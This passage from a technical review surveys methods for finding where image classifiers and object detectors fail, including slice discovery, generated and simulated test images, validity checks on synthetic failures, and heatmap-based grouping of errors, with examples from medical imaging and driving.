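$$c=\frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}+e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

If the hypothesis describes a real weakness, errors should become more common as *c* rises. GH-ESD sorts the objects that score above 0.5, fits a line to each window of neighbouring objects, and keeps the hypothesis if the steepest line has a slope above 0.2. Picking the steepest of many small windows makes chance findings more likely, but a stricter variant based on rank correlation did about as well, which eases this concern somewhat.

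The hypothesis about "very distant cars" was rejected because errors did not rise consistently with the score. The hypothesis about cars severely hidden by trees was rejected because the data held too few examples to test it. A carmaker should therefore collect more photographs of cars hidden by trees before ruling out that condition as a source of errors.

To compare methods, Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark of more than 12,000 everyday photographs, street scenes and faces. Three researchers studied the errors of four detectors and defined 21 failure patterns. Annotators spent 1,500 hours marking the objects that fit these patterns and those for a related task. The benchmark measures precision at 10, the share of a slice's ten highest-ranked objects that belong to the known pattern. GH-ESD scored 0.73 and HiBug2, which combines tags, scored 0.63. GH-ESD's lead may be smaller on real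 data, which also contains scattered errors that fit no pattern. The benchmark has no such errors because the researchers replaced every prediction outside the known patterns with the correct answer.

GH-ESD's sentences also gave a much shorter list to review than HiBug2's tags. HiBug2 produced 3,666 tag combinations, 36% of which matched a known pattern, while GH-ESD produced 102 hypotheses, 74% of which did. Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote hypotheses for GH-ESD and judged the matches, so its judgments may have been biased towards its own wording. Most of the useful hypotheses came from the language model's general knowledge. Used alone, these hypotheses scored 0.62, while those drawn from the images scored 0.21. GH-ESD is therefore partly an automated version of the expert's list, and probably misses some of the same patterns.

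Zhang and colleagues also retrained a detector with extra weight on images of bicycles partly hidden by a person. Its average precision, a standard detection score, rose from 27.2 to 33.6 on bicycles, compared with 28.6 after ordinary retraining. But the weighted retraining used a learning rate five times higher, so the extra weight on these images may not explain all of the improvement.

### Clustering embeddings

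A program can also group images by their embeddings, without attributes or tags. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) introduced GEORGE, which clusters the classifier's own embeddings separately for each class. Misses and correct detections of the same disease can then fall into different clusters. For each subclass on which the classifier did badly, GEORGE found a cluster that contained much of it, though often mixed with other images. In a skin-lesion dataset, it split the images that had no coloured patch beside the lesion across several clusters, because those images were of two distinct kinds. One failure condition can therefore appear as several slices.

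Spotlight, as Eyuboglu and colleagues describe it, looks for a region of the embeddings where the loss is high. The region needs a minimum size, which they set at 2% of the data, or it would shrink to a handful of errors. A miss and a false alarm can have the same loss, so one region may contain both. Spotlight doesn't describe the region, so someone has to look at the images and guess what they have in common.

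Domino addresses both problems. It embeds the images with a model such as CLIP, which puts images and phrases in the same space, and then fits a mixture model. A mixture model assumes that each example came from one of several hidden groups and looks for the groups that make the data most likely. Domino maximises

$$\ell=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sum_{j=1}^{k}P(S_j)\;P(z_i\mid S_j)\;P(y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}\;P(\hat y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

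The outer sum runs over the *n* images and the inner one over the *k* groups. The factors are:

- *P(S<sub>j</sub>)*, the share of all images that belong to group *j*.
- *P(z<sub>i</sub> | S<sub>j</sub>)*, how well the embedding of image *i* fits the group. Domino gives each group a centre and a spread, and this factor falls as the image gets further from the centre.
- *P(y<sub>i</sub> | S<sub>j</sub>)*, the share of the group that has the same true label as image *i*.
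- *P(ŷ<sub>i</sub> | S<sub>j</sub>)*, the share of the group for which the classifier made the same prediction.

The exponent *γ* sets how much labels and predictions count compared with appearance. At zero, Domino becomes an ordinary clustering method that ignores errors. Suppose a missed pneumothorax could belong to either of two groups that are alike except that the classifier predicted "no pneumothorax" for 90% of one and 30% of the other. With *γ* at 1, the image is 3 times as likely to belong to the first group. With *γ* at 10, the value used in the experiments, it is 3<sup>10</sup>, or about 59,000, times as likely. Without a high *γ*, the embedding's many dimensions would outweigh the classifier's error. But a high value can group images that share an error and little else, so Eyuboglu and colleagues suggest lowering it when slices look incoherent and raising it when they contain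 too few errors.

Domino fits 25 groups and keeps those in which the labels and predictions differ most. To describe a group, it averages the embeddings of the group's images, subtracts the average for the most common class, and picks the closest phrase from a prepared list. Without the subtraction, the description of a group of missed pneumothoraces might just be "pneumothorax".

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings, each with a known weak slice. It found the slice in 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. A 36% rate is still low for a tool meant to support a safety decision. The rate may slightly understate Domino's value, because a trained model can have other real weaknesses, and finding one of those instead counted as a failure.

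Simply sorting the images into correct detections, misses, false alarms and correct rejections beat Domino's clustering when the cause was a spurious feature. If a model relies on chest drains, most of the pneumothoraces it misses have no drain, so the misses are already close to the slice being sought. A team can try this in an afternoon before setting up a mixture model.

### Adding reports and metadata to chest X-rays

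Liu and colleagues extended Domino to use the other information that hospitals keep. They used MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a public collection of chest X-rays with radiologists' reports and metadata such as the X-ray view. They turned the metadata into short texts, embedded everything with a biomedical model similar to CLIP, joined the embeddings with equal weight, and ran the mixture model with *γ* set to 10.

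The researchers planted three failures so that they would know the right answers. They trained a pneumothorax classifier on data in which tubes and other support devices were correlated with the absence of pneumothorax, with a coefficient of 0.7. They trained a classifier for enlarged hearts on data in which only 2% of the positive examples were side views. For a classifier of abnormal findings, they flipped the training labels of 30% of the abnormal frontal films.

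Each set-up had 100 bootstrap iterations. Each iteration drew 1,000 training and 300 test images and trained a new classifier. The affected group always made up 20% of the test set, or 60 images. The table gives the average precision at 10. The last row is the share of all misclassified images that had the planted attribute, which is the precision expected from picking errors at random.

| Information used | Support devices | Rare side view | Noisy labels |
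|---|---|---|---|
| Images only | 0.567 | 0.621 | 0.667 |
| Images and reports | 0.565 | 0.696 | 0.649 |
| Images, reports and metadata | 0.568 | 0.742 | 0.513 |
| Reports only | 0.578 | 0.736 | 0.687 |
| Metadata only | 0.538 | 0.909 | 0.364 |
| Reports and metadata | 0.551 | 0.852 | 0.744 |
| Images and metadata | 0.638 | 0.761 | 0.687 |
| No grouping | 0.472 | 0.301 | 0.672 |

The errors were concentrated in the rare side-view films. Metadata alone scored 0.909 on these because a single recorded word distinguished them from the other films. The images also show the view, but their embeddings reflect many other differences between patients too.

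The metadata recorded the view in the noisy-label experiment too, so missing information can't explain the drop to 0.364. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to how the errors were distributed. The wrong labels made the classifier worse on both abnormal and normal films, and the badly classified normal films outnumbered the planted group, which was only a fifth of the test set. The mixture model tends to form large clusters, and Domino's weighting draws it towards groups with many errors, so its clusters around the planted group were unstable. With metadata alone, more than half of the runs produced no valid slice. Every version improved when the researchers raised the affected share from 20% to 30%, which suggests that the small test set caused much of the problem.

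Under noisy labels, images alone scored 0.667, no better than random picking, which scored 0.672. When sources are weighted equally, an uninformative one can dilute a useful one. Adding images to reports and metadata lowered the score from 0.852 to 0.742 on the side view, and from 0.744 to 0.513 under noisy labels.

Liu and colleagues described each slice with words that were more common in its records than in those of correctly classified films of the same class. For the first two failures the words were accurate, with "tube" and "line" for the devices and "lateral" for the side view. For the noisy labels, the word was "portable". Hospitals take frontal films with portable machines when patients can't leave their beds, so the word points to frontal films. But a hospital that read "portable" might blame the machine or the sicker patients, when the cause was wrong labels in the training data.

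These scores are probably better than an auditor would get. The program could return up to five slices per run, and the researchers reported the score of the one that best matched the planted failure. An auditor who doesn't know which failure was planted has to investigate all of them.

### Choosing a method for the data at hand

| Data available | Where to start | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
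| Recorded attributes | SliceLine, with a high weight on error | Cannot find anything unrecorded; may discard rare conditions |
| Reports | Domino on the report text, with metadata if available | Words may point to something that merely accompanies the cause |
| Images only | Sort by type of error, then tag the images or run Domino | Wrong tags; clusters that nobody can describe |
| Access to model internals | Cluster the classifier's own embeddings, as GEORGE does | Works best for spurious features |

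Recorded attributes are the best place to start, even when richer data exist, because searching them takes little compute and the attributes that define each slice also describe it.

Access to a classifier's internals is of limited help in finding groups of errors. On ordinary photographs, Eyuboglu and colleagues found that the classifier's own embeddings scored nearly 15 percentage points lower than CLIP's. A classifier that never learned to distinguish two kinds of tumour will have similar embeddings for both, so clustering can't separate them. The gap was much smaller when the errors came from spurious features. A model that relies on chest drains has to represent them, so its embeddings can reveal the problem even if nobody tagged the drains.

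### How slice discovery goes wrong

Clusters can be incoherent. When Gannamaneni and colleagues ran Domino on the celebrity portraits, its top slice contained 64% of all the classifier's misses, which made it little more than a list of errors, and its description was too generic to use. Spotlight's top slice contained 33% of the misses, but the researchers struggled to tell what its images had in common. Searching the human tags had shown that the classifier did worst on people who wore hats and had another attribute, such as being a woman.

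A slice may also reflect wrong labels in the test set. Suppose a program extracts labels from reports and misreads a phrase that one clinic uses. The classifier's correct answers on that clinic's films then count as errors, and slice discovery returns the clinic as a failure condition. An expert who doesn't know the classifier's answers should reread a sample of films from each slice before anyone tries to explain the slice. This won't catch every wrong label, because a classifier trained on the same wrong labels may repeat them, and those errors then count as correct answers.

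The description often comes from a second model that has no information about why the first one failed. *AttributionScanner* (2024) warns that Domino's approach can be counterproductive when the images differ too much from those the describing model was trained on. For this reason, Eyuboglu and colleagues trained their own embedding models on films and reports for chest X-rays. Even then, Domino can only choose from its list of phrases. Radiologists seldom write that a patient has no chest drain, so a list drawn from reports may lack a phrase for that condition, which mattered most in the chest-drain study. *CB-SLICE* (2026) tries to avoid the problem by building slices from concepts that the classifier uses.

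The error rate of a Domino slice is also poor evidence for its description, because Domino used the errors to form the slice. Suppose 45 of the 50 films in a slice are misses and the description is "portable". The team should find every portable film of a diseased patient in the dataset, including those outside the slice, and recalculate the miss rate. If it is 12%, compared with 10% for other films, the description explains almost none of the slice's 90% miss rate. A larger gap still needs a test on fresh data, since a program that examines thousands of groups will find some with high error rates by chance.

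No method can find a failure that the data don't contain, such as a failure at night when all the pictures were taken during the day. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that a tool like Domino could give its users a false sense of security, and the danger is greatest when the test set resembles the training set. GH-ESD could still generate "pedestrian at night" as a possible failure from general knowledge, but there would be no pictures to test it on.

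## Generating test inputs for conditions the data lack

A carmaker with no night photographs can send out a camera crew after dark. This works for a single common condition, but combinations of conditions are much rarer. If fog, heavy rain and deep dusk each appear in 2% of street images, and they occur independently, all three appear together in 8 images per million. A collection of 100,000 images would contain fewer than one such image on average.

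Real weather also changes several things at once. *FogDrive* (2026) points out that real fog comes with different light and traffic, and that researchers don't choose its density and usually lack a fog-free image of the same scene. If a detector misses more people on a foggy morning, the dim light could be the cause. The FogDrive dataset has about 660 simulated driving scenes, each in four versions that differ only in fog. One version is clear, and the others have visibility of about 165, 100 and 50 metres.

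Hospitals have a similar shortage. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) started with more than 160,000 chest X-rays and needed a test set of women X-rayed on one manufacturer's machines, with the same mix of ages and disease as their comparison group. The set contained 910 X-rays, 65 of which showed pneumonia.

Generated images can fill such gaps, but an error on a generated image may be the generator's fault rather than the classifier's.

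### Moving images towards failure

In 2022, Le Coz and colleagues developed a method that searches for failure conditions without needing a list of possible ones in advance. It uses StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN trains two networks against each other. The generator makes images, and the discriminator tries to distinguish them from real ones. After training, the generator can turn a list of random numbers into a new image. StyleGAN2 first converts this list into a longer one, the style vector, in which each number tends to control one visual attribute. If the generator makes faces, changing one number might alter the hairstyle, and changing another might add glasses.

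The researchers fed the generator's images straight into the classifier. They could then calculate how the score for the correct answer changes when one style number increases slightly. Averaged over *n* images, this is

$$g_j=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\partial\, C_{y_k}(G(s_k))}{\partial s_{k,j}}$$

Here *s<sub>k</sub>* is the style vector of image *k*, *G* is the generator, and *C<sub>y<sub>k</sub></sub>* is the classifier's score for the true class. Style dimensions with a large *g<sub>j</sub>* have the most influence, and the sign of *g<sub>j</sub>* shows which direction of change does harm. The calculation requires the classifier's weights, so a hospital that sees only a product's outputs can't do it.

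To see what a dimension does, the researchers took the average image of a class and changed one style number in the harmful direction until the true-class score fell to 0.50. The scores for all classes add up to 1, so no other class can score higher while the true class is above 0.50. The resulting image therefore shows roughly the smallest change along that dimension that produces an error.

They tried the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, after adding blur and noise to half the images. A classifier trained on this mixture of clean and altered images reached 97% accuracy. Of the ten most influential dimensions, three added noise, three distorted the digit's shape, three hid part of it and one made it fainter. The researchers had not added distortion, occlusion or faintness, so the method can find conditions its users did not put in. People still had to look at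 the images and name each effect.

The classifier failed on images of a 4 when they became noisy or misshapen, and on images of a 3 when they turned into an 8, a 1 or a 5. But a 3 that has become an 8 has a new true label, so a classifier that classifies it as an 8 is correct. Some of the entries for the digit 3 are therefore not failures.

Averaging can also hide a condition. If a classifier fails on both very thin and very thick strokes, extra thickness raises the score for thin digits and lowers it for thick ones. These effects can cancel out in the average, so thickness gets a low rank.

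The main limitation is that the experiment used only MNIST, whose small grey digits have far fewer attributes than a street scene with many objects. Applying the method to a real photograph also requires first finding a style vector that reproduces it. A follow-up by Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed (2024), *Explaining an image classifier with a generative model conditioned by uncertainty*, also used MNIST. It lets the user request images on which the classifier will have a given confidence, such as 0.7, but the classifier's actual confidence matched the request only loosely. Searching for low confidence also misses silent failures, in which the classifier is confident but wrong.

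### Starting from a description

With a text-to-image model, a team can describe a condition in words and generate test images of it. Le Coz, Ouertatani and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration of Image Classifier Failures with Bayesian Optimization and Text-to-Image Models*, tested whether a classifier could recognise dogs. They varied the weather, place, time of day, viewpoint and the dog's colour, which left 1,032 combinations after they removed impossible ones such as snow inside a house. For each combination, they filled in a template sentence, generated images from it with Stable Diffusion, and measured the classifier's accuracy on 50 of them.

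The classifier was more than 99% accurate on ordinary photographs and 98% accurate on white dogs seen from the side on a sunny beach, but only 66% accurate on blue dogs seen from behind on a foggy mountain at night. The 66% figure is based on 50 images, so it is uncertain by about 13 points either way. A team should take the attributes from the operating domain. Otherwise it will spend time testing conditions that never occur, such as blue dogs.

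Testing every combination took about 200 hours on one graphics processor, so the researchers looked for a way to test fewer. After each test, a simple model predicted the accuracy of the remaining combinations from their attributes, and the program chose the one most likely to be less accurate than any tested so far. This approach, called Bayesian optimisation, found all of the worst 10% after testing roughly 30–40% of the combinations. Choosing tests to cover all pairs or triples of attribute values was little better than choosing at random.

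The predictive model was a linear regression that adds up a separate effect for each attribute. It quickly learns that night is harder than day, but it can't represent two attributes that are harmful only in combination. Le Coz and colleagues acknowledge that the search can miss a combination that is difficult for a different reason from the others. A team that stops early should therefore use some of its tests on randomly chosen combinations.

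### Changing the scanner but not the patient

For medical images, it is often most useful to know how the same patient would look on another scanner. Stammel and colleagues trained a generator on images together with the scanner type and, for X-rays, the patient's recorded sex. To change an image, the program infers the hidden variables that describe it, replaces the scanner label, and rebuilds the image from the same hidden variables, which is meant to preserve the patient's anatomy. They call the results counterfactuals, a term also used for images altered just enough to change a classifier's answer, which serve as explanations.

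Researchers trained pneumonia classifiers on X-rays from one manufacturer's machines, Philips or IDC, and tested them on real X-rays from the other's and on images generated to resemble those. For comparison, they also tested the classifiers on X-rays with simple changes to brightness, contrast, sharpness or blur. Performance dropped substantially on real Philips X-rays. Estimates of the change in average precision were off by 0.017 on average with the generated images, and by 0.041 to 0.045 with the simple changes. Performance improved on real IDC X-rays, and only the generated images predicted this.

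Across both scanners, predicted and real changes in performance had a correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.30 for the best simple change. Performance fell on one scanner and rose on the other, so predicting the direction correctly is enough to produce a high correlation. Kendall's tau, which measures how well the predictions put pairs of results in order, was only 0.49 across the 18 results (nine classifiers per scanner). Of the 153 pairs, 81 compare results from different scanners. Predicting the direction correctly puts all 81 in order, and guessing the order of the rest would give a tau of about 0.53. The generated films therefore predicted which change of scanner would reduce performance, but apparently not which classifiers would be least affected.

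The method also worked for grading breast density in mammograms. It predicted the direction of the change in 96% of cases, but underestimated the size. For one scanner, the Senograph 2000D, its average error was 0.031, hardly better than the 0.033 from a simple brightness correction. A hospital can use such a test as a warning that a new scanner may cause trouble, but not to estimate its error rate with that scanner. It also can't test a scanner that nobody has used yet, because the generator needs images from that scanner, although the images don't need disease labels.

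### Searching the settings of a scene

A driving simulator builds each image from parameters such as the height of the sun, the amount of rain and the distance to a pedestrian. Because the program placed the pedestrian, it also knows the correct answer. A search can then look for settings that cause errors, provided it has a number to improve. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, use the following objective for image generators, and it works equally well for a classifier that reads simulated images:

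$$\text{fitness}(x)=\sigma_{\text{expected}}(x)-\max_{i\neq\text{expected}}\sigma_i(x)$$

An image's fitness is the classifier's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. With scores of 0.7 and 0.2, the fitness is 0.5. A negative value means the classifier has made an error, so the search minimizes fitness. An evolutionary search starts with slight variations of an image that the classifier labels correctly. It keeps the variations with the lowest fitness, combines their settings in pairs, adds random changes, and repeats these steps until it finds an error.

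Such a search finds individual errors, but an engineer also needs to know where errors begin. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, mapped this boundary for three vehicle detectors. They took 7,481 real street photographs and added artificial fog, darkness and rain, among other effects. With nine levels of each, three effects give 729 combinations. A detector passed a combination if its F1 score was at least 0.65:

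$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

*TP* is the number of vehicles it found, *FP* the number of false detections and *FN* the number of vehicles it missed.

After each test, a statistical model called a Gaussian process estimates the score *μ* at every untested combination *z*, along with an uncertainty *s*. With *t* as the pass mark and Φ as the cumulative normal distribution, the probability of passing and the total doubt are

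$$p_z=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_z-t}{s_z}\right),\qquad U=\sum_z p_z(1-p_z)$$

Doubt about a combination is greatest when *p* is 0.5. In one run, the estimate for moderate fog in near-darkness was 0.658 with an uncertainty of 0.078, which gives a 54% chance of passing. The program tested this combination, which failed with a score of 0.643. The program chooses each test by how much the result should reduce *U* across the whole grid, so it gives priority to tests that also reduce doubt about neighbouring combinations.

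The search stopped after an average of 69 of the 729 combinations. In 188 of 190 runs, it wrongly passed at most 5% of the failing combinations and wrongly failed at most 5% of the passing ones. In the other two runs, the detector failed on only 6 or 13 combinations, and the search missed one of them. A carmaker with a good detector should expect this kind of mistake, because it will have few failing combinations.

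The boundary also depended heavily on the detector. The detector with the best score in clear weather was the only one to fail in moderate fog and full darkness. A map made for one detector was wrong about another 34.5% of the time, compared with 0.95% for the detector it was made for. A carmaker that replaces its detector therefore has to repeat the tests. Li and colleagues leave open whether the boundaries hold in natural weather on a new road.

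Other generators create traffic rather than weather. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes RADE, which generates the paths of several vehicles at a risk level the user chooses. This mainly tests how the car plans its movements, because a detector may find every vehicle in a dangerous scene if the light is good.

### SEDE: from settings to readable rules

After a search returns a thousand failing images, someone still has to work out what they have in common. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues automated this step with a program called SEDE (*Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events*, 2022). They applied it to networks that analyze images of a driver's face from a camera inside the car, for uses such as detecting drowsiness.

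SEDE begins with real photographs that the network got wrong, which an earlier tool, HUDD, groups by their heatmaps. For each group, it runs three evolutionary searches over the simulator's settings:

1. Find images that resemble the group but differ from each other as much as possible. Without this variety, all the images might happen to show people with blue eyes, and a rule could blame eye colour.
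2. For each of these images, find a similar one that the network gets wrong.
3. For each wrong image, find a similar one that the network gets right.

The last search matters because pairs of similar images with different outcomes show where failure begins. A rule-learning algorithm called PART then receives the settings of each image and whether the network was right. It might produce this list, in which the first matching line applies:

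| Order | Head position | Network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Turned more than 50.34° | Wrong |
| 2 | Turned less than 13.34° | Right |
| 3 | Tilted more than 60° and turned more than 30° | Wrong |
| 4 | Tilted 60° or less | Right |
| 5 | Anything else | Wrong |

The list can be shortened to two conditions under which the network fails: the head is turned more than about 50°, or it is turned more than about 13° and tilted more than 60°. An engineer can estimate how often drivers hold their heads this way from these conditions, but not from a folder of failing images. PART leaves out any property shared by the images the network classifies correctly and incorrectly, such as looking upwards, so SEDE adds the range of those settings to the rule afterwards.

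To test the rules, Fahmy and colleagues generated 500 new images for each one. With their more detailed simulator, a network that classifies head position was right on 85.2% of random simulated images, but on only 34.0% to 66.6% of images that matched a rule. Across three networks, accuracy was significantly lower for 25 of 26 rules. Another five groups of real errors produced no rule. Rules can only describe failures in terms of the simulator's settings, and in one of these groups the cause may have been jewellery, which the simulator can't draw.

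These tests used simulated images, so they don't establish that the rules hold for real drivers. Retraining gives indirect evidence that they do. After the researchers added simulated images that matched the rules to the training data, the same network's accuracy on real photographs rose from 51.0% to 69.7%. Adding as many random simulated images raised it only to 55.6%. The other two networks gained 4.5 and 6.1 points with the images that matched the rules and got worse with random ones. The researchers retrained each network three times and kept the version that scored best on the test photographs, which inflates all the results, but they did so for every method. More seriously, the real test photographs for head position all came from one person. Nobody has shown that the rules carry over to real road scenes, because the industrial partner had no such case to provide.

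### Checking that a synthetic failure is real

An error on a synthetic image can mislead in three ways. The image may show something that couldn't occur, its true label may have changed, or it may contain traces of the generator that confuse the classifier but don't exist in camera images. These problems are more common among errors than among all generated images, because a search for errors also favors images that have them.

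*DILLEMA* (2025) shows how large the effect can be. Human reviewers found that all but one of 300 randomly chosen images, generated by altering existing photographs, had kept their labels. But among the images the classifier got wrong, people considered only 82.7% valid. A team that checked only a random sample would conclude that nearly all its images were valid, although about one in six of its "failures" was false. Reviewers should therefore check the errors, labeling each image before they see the intended label or the classifier's answer. For X-rays, the reviewers have to be radiologists. Stammel and colleagues list such a review as future work.

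Automatic filters reduce the work but make their own mistakes. *DiffGAN* (2024) removes images that fall below a similarity threshold. It set the threshold by manually inspecting images and used three independent reviewers, but acknowledges that the filter may also discard some valid images. In the dog experiment, CLIP compared each image with all 1,032 descriptions, and the researchers kept the image only if the intended description matched best. They sometimes had to generate hundreds of images to get 50. This check covers the dog and the weather, but not whether the picture looks like a photograph. Nearly all the pictures of a green dog in the mountains on a rainy night came out as cartoons, while changing "raining" to "snowing" produced realistic ones. Low accuracy on the rainy pictures could therefore be due more to the cartoon style than to the rain.

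Reviewers can't see every trace of the generator that affects a classifier, so checking the images by eye needs to be paired with a control. The team can pass ordinary images through the generator without changing the condition and measure the classifier's error rate again. If a detector misses 5% of people in the original photographs, 15% after the images pass through the generator unchanged in condition, and 25% when the generator also adds fog, then the fog accounts for about 10 of the 20 extra points and the generator accounts for the rest.

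A stronger check compares synthetic images with real ones taken under the same condition. The real images have to match the synthetic ones in other respects, or a different mix of patients could explain any difference between the two sets. Stammel and colleagues matched X-rays by age group and pneumonia, and mammograms by breast density. When real images of a condition are scarce, a team can still make this comparison for a related condition with more data. If generated light fog affects the detector as real light fog does, the detector's results on generated dense fog are more credible, though they remain an extrapolation.

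Driving engineers call the difference between simulated and real results the reality gap. Practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) said that a simulator can be good enough for testing how a car plans and steers, but unsuitable for testing what it detects. Light, shadows and sensor behaviour are costly or difficult to reproduce. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) supports this view. It compared driving tests in pure simulation, with a physical vehicle in the loop, in mixed reality (which combines real and virtual surroundings) and in the real world. Differences in what the system perceived changed its behaviour more than differences in how the vehicle responded to commands. Mixed reality reproduced the real failures best.

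Before measuring the gap between simulation and reality, a team should run each simulated scenario several times. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) warns that some simulators give different outcomes for the same test. If a simulated car fails to detect a pedestrian in three runs out of ten, one safe run on a test track doesn't contradict the simulator.

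## What heatmaps show about why a classifier fails

Once slice discovery or a generator has produced a set of failing images, heatmaps can help a team work out what causes the errors. A heatmap colours the parts of an image that most influenced the classifier's output. If the coloured area on a misread X-ray covers a hospital's marker instead of the lung, the team has reason to suspect that the marker caused the error.

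### How Grad-CAM computes a heatmap

Selvaraju, Das and colleagues (2016) introduced Grad-CAM, one of the most widely used heatmap methods. It works on convolutional networks, which pass an image through layers that detect patterns. The last of these layers produces a stack of small grids called feature maps, each with high values where the network detected one pattern, such as a thin bright line. ResNet-50, a common network, turns an image 224 pixels wide into 2,048 feature maps of 7 by 7 cells.

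Grad-CAM first calculates how much each feature map matters for a class *c*, such as "pneumothorax":

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

Here *A<sup>k</sup><sub>ij</sub>* is the value in row *i* and column *j* of feature map *k*, *y<sup>c</sup>* is the network's score for the class, and *Z* is the number of cells. The derivative measures how fast the score would rise if that one value rose slightly. Grad-CAM then adds up the feature maps, weighted by their importance, and replaces negative totals with zero:

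$$L^c_{ij}=\max\Big(0,\;\sum_k\alpha_k^c A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

Software enlarges the result to the size of the image and lays it on top in colour.

Suppose a tiny network has only two feature maps, each with four cells:

$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}0&4\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

If the average derivatives are 0.5 for the first map and −0.2 for the second, the weighted sum and the heatmap are

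$$0.5A^1-0.2A^2=\begin{pmatrix}-0.6&1.8\\0&0.1\end{pmatrix}\;\rightarrow\;L=\begin{pmatrix}0&1.8\\0&0.1\end{pmatrix}$$

The heatmap is bright in the top right, so something there raised the score for pneumothorax, but the heatmap doesn't show what. On a real X-ray, that corner could contain the edge of a collapsed lung, a chest drain and a printed letter. Separate feature maps might respond to each of them, but Grad-CAM adds the maps together, which loses that distinction. The grid is also coarse, with 7 by 7 cells that each cover 32 by 32 pixels.

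The pattern in the top-left cell lowered the score, but Grad-CAM replaced the cell's −0.6 with zero and left it blank. If the network missed a pneumothorax in this image, that pattern may have caused the miss. A team investigating misses should therefore compute a second heatmap with the sign of the score reversed, which in this example would mark only the top-left cell.

A heatmap cannot show some causes of failure because they have no location in the image. For example, a classifier may miss a pneumothorax because the patient has no chest drain, and a heatmap cannot mark a missing drain.

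### Grouping errors by their heatmaps

Reading heatmaps one at a time is slow, and people tend to remember the striking ones. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) introduces HUDD, the search tool that produces SEDE's groups of errors. HUDD groups errors by heatmap, on the assumption that errors with the same cause have similar heatmaps. An engineer then looks at a few images from each group and names what they share.

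HUDD doesn't use Grad-CAM. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the network's output and passes "relevance" back through the layers. Each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions:

$$R_i=\sum_l\frac{z_{il}}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'l}}\,R_l$$

*R<sub>l</sub>* is the relevance of neuron *l*, and *z<sub>il</sub>* is the contribution that neuron *i* in the layer below made to it. If a neuron has a relevance of 10, and two neurons below it contributed 3 and 1, they receive relevances of 7.5 and 2.5. This gives a heatmap for the image and for every layer inside the network. Fahmy and colleagues preferred the inner layers because these leave out details such as the background.

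The program then works as follows:

1. For each layer, it measures the distance between the heatmaps of every pair of failing images.
2. It starts with each image in its own group and repeatedly merges groups, keeping the images within each group as similar as possible.
3. It stops merging at the point where fewer groups would mean much less similar images.
4. It keeps the layer whose groups are the most tightly packed.

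The tests covered six networks, four of them for driver-monitoring systems that IEE, a car-parts supplier, was developing. One network, which sorts a driver's gaze into eight directions, made 5,371 errors on simulated eyes. HUDD sorted these errors into 16 groups. An engineer who looks at five images per group would see 80 images, or 1.5% of the errors. For the other networks, the share was between 4% and 23%.

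Some of the groups for the gaze network were easy to name. In one, the pupil was barely visible, and in another, the gaze was close to the border between two directions. A third contained eyes looking straight ahead. None of the eight labels was correct for these images, because there is no "centre" label. The network's predictions for them varied, but HUDD still grouped them together. The engineers have to add a ninth label to fix this failure, since more training images wouldn't fix it.

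To check the groups more objectively, Fahmy and colleagues listed values of simulator settings that were likely to cause errors, such as a gaze angle on the border between two labels. A group counted as explained if one of these settings varied at least 50% less within the group than among all errors and its average was close to a listed value. For the gaze network, 87% of HUDD's groups met this test, compared with 57% for a network that detects closed eyes and 88% for one that classifies head position.

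The test is easy to pass. The borders between gaze directions are 45° apart, and an average counted as close to a border if it lay within a quarter of that distance on either side. Half of all possible angles meet this requirement, so a group of eyes that merely look in a similar direction would have a 50% chance of passing.

The groups that failed the test are arguably more useful. Two groups for head position showed faces with visible white teeth, which never appeared in the training images. Several groups for closed eyes showed narrow, almond-shaped eyes. The simulator had no setting for either property, so these groups could not pass the test, but a carmaker would want to know that its drowsiness detector may fail on drivers with narrow eyes.

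HUDD also picks new training images that resemble the groups. Retraining on them raised the head-position network's accuracy from 44.1% to 68.1%. But the better of two simpler ways of picking images raised it to 66.7%, and across all six networks HUDD's advantage was only 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points. Most of the improvement came from having more images, so the improvement is weak evidence that the groups reflect real causes.

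### Grouping without heatmaps

HUDD needs access to the inside of the network, which a carmaker that buys a finished product may not have. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022) presents an alternative called SAFE, which also groups errors for an engineer to inspect but doesn't use heatmaps. SAFE passes each failing image through VGG-16, a network trained on everyday photographs, to get an embedding. It then shortens the embeddings and groups them with DBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense regions of any shape.

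Attaoui and colleagues applied the same generous test to both tools, and also counted how many of the listed causes appeared in at least one group:

| Network | Groups explained, HUDD | Groups explained, SAFE | Listed causes found, HUDD | Listed causes found, SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 87% | 86% | 71% | 92% |
| Closed eyes | 57% | 100% | 50% | 64% |
| Head position | 88% | 90% | 60% | 80% |

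SAFE's figures are medians of ten runs, while HUDD ran only once per network because comparing its heatmaps is slow. SAFE also produced more groups for all three networks, which gave it more chances to match a listed cause. Even so, SAFE had no information about what influenced the network and did at least as well as HUDD, which is built on that information.

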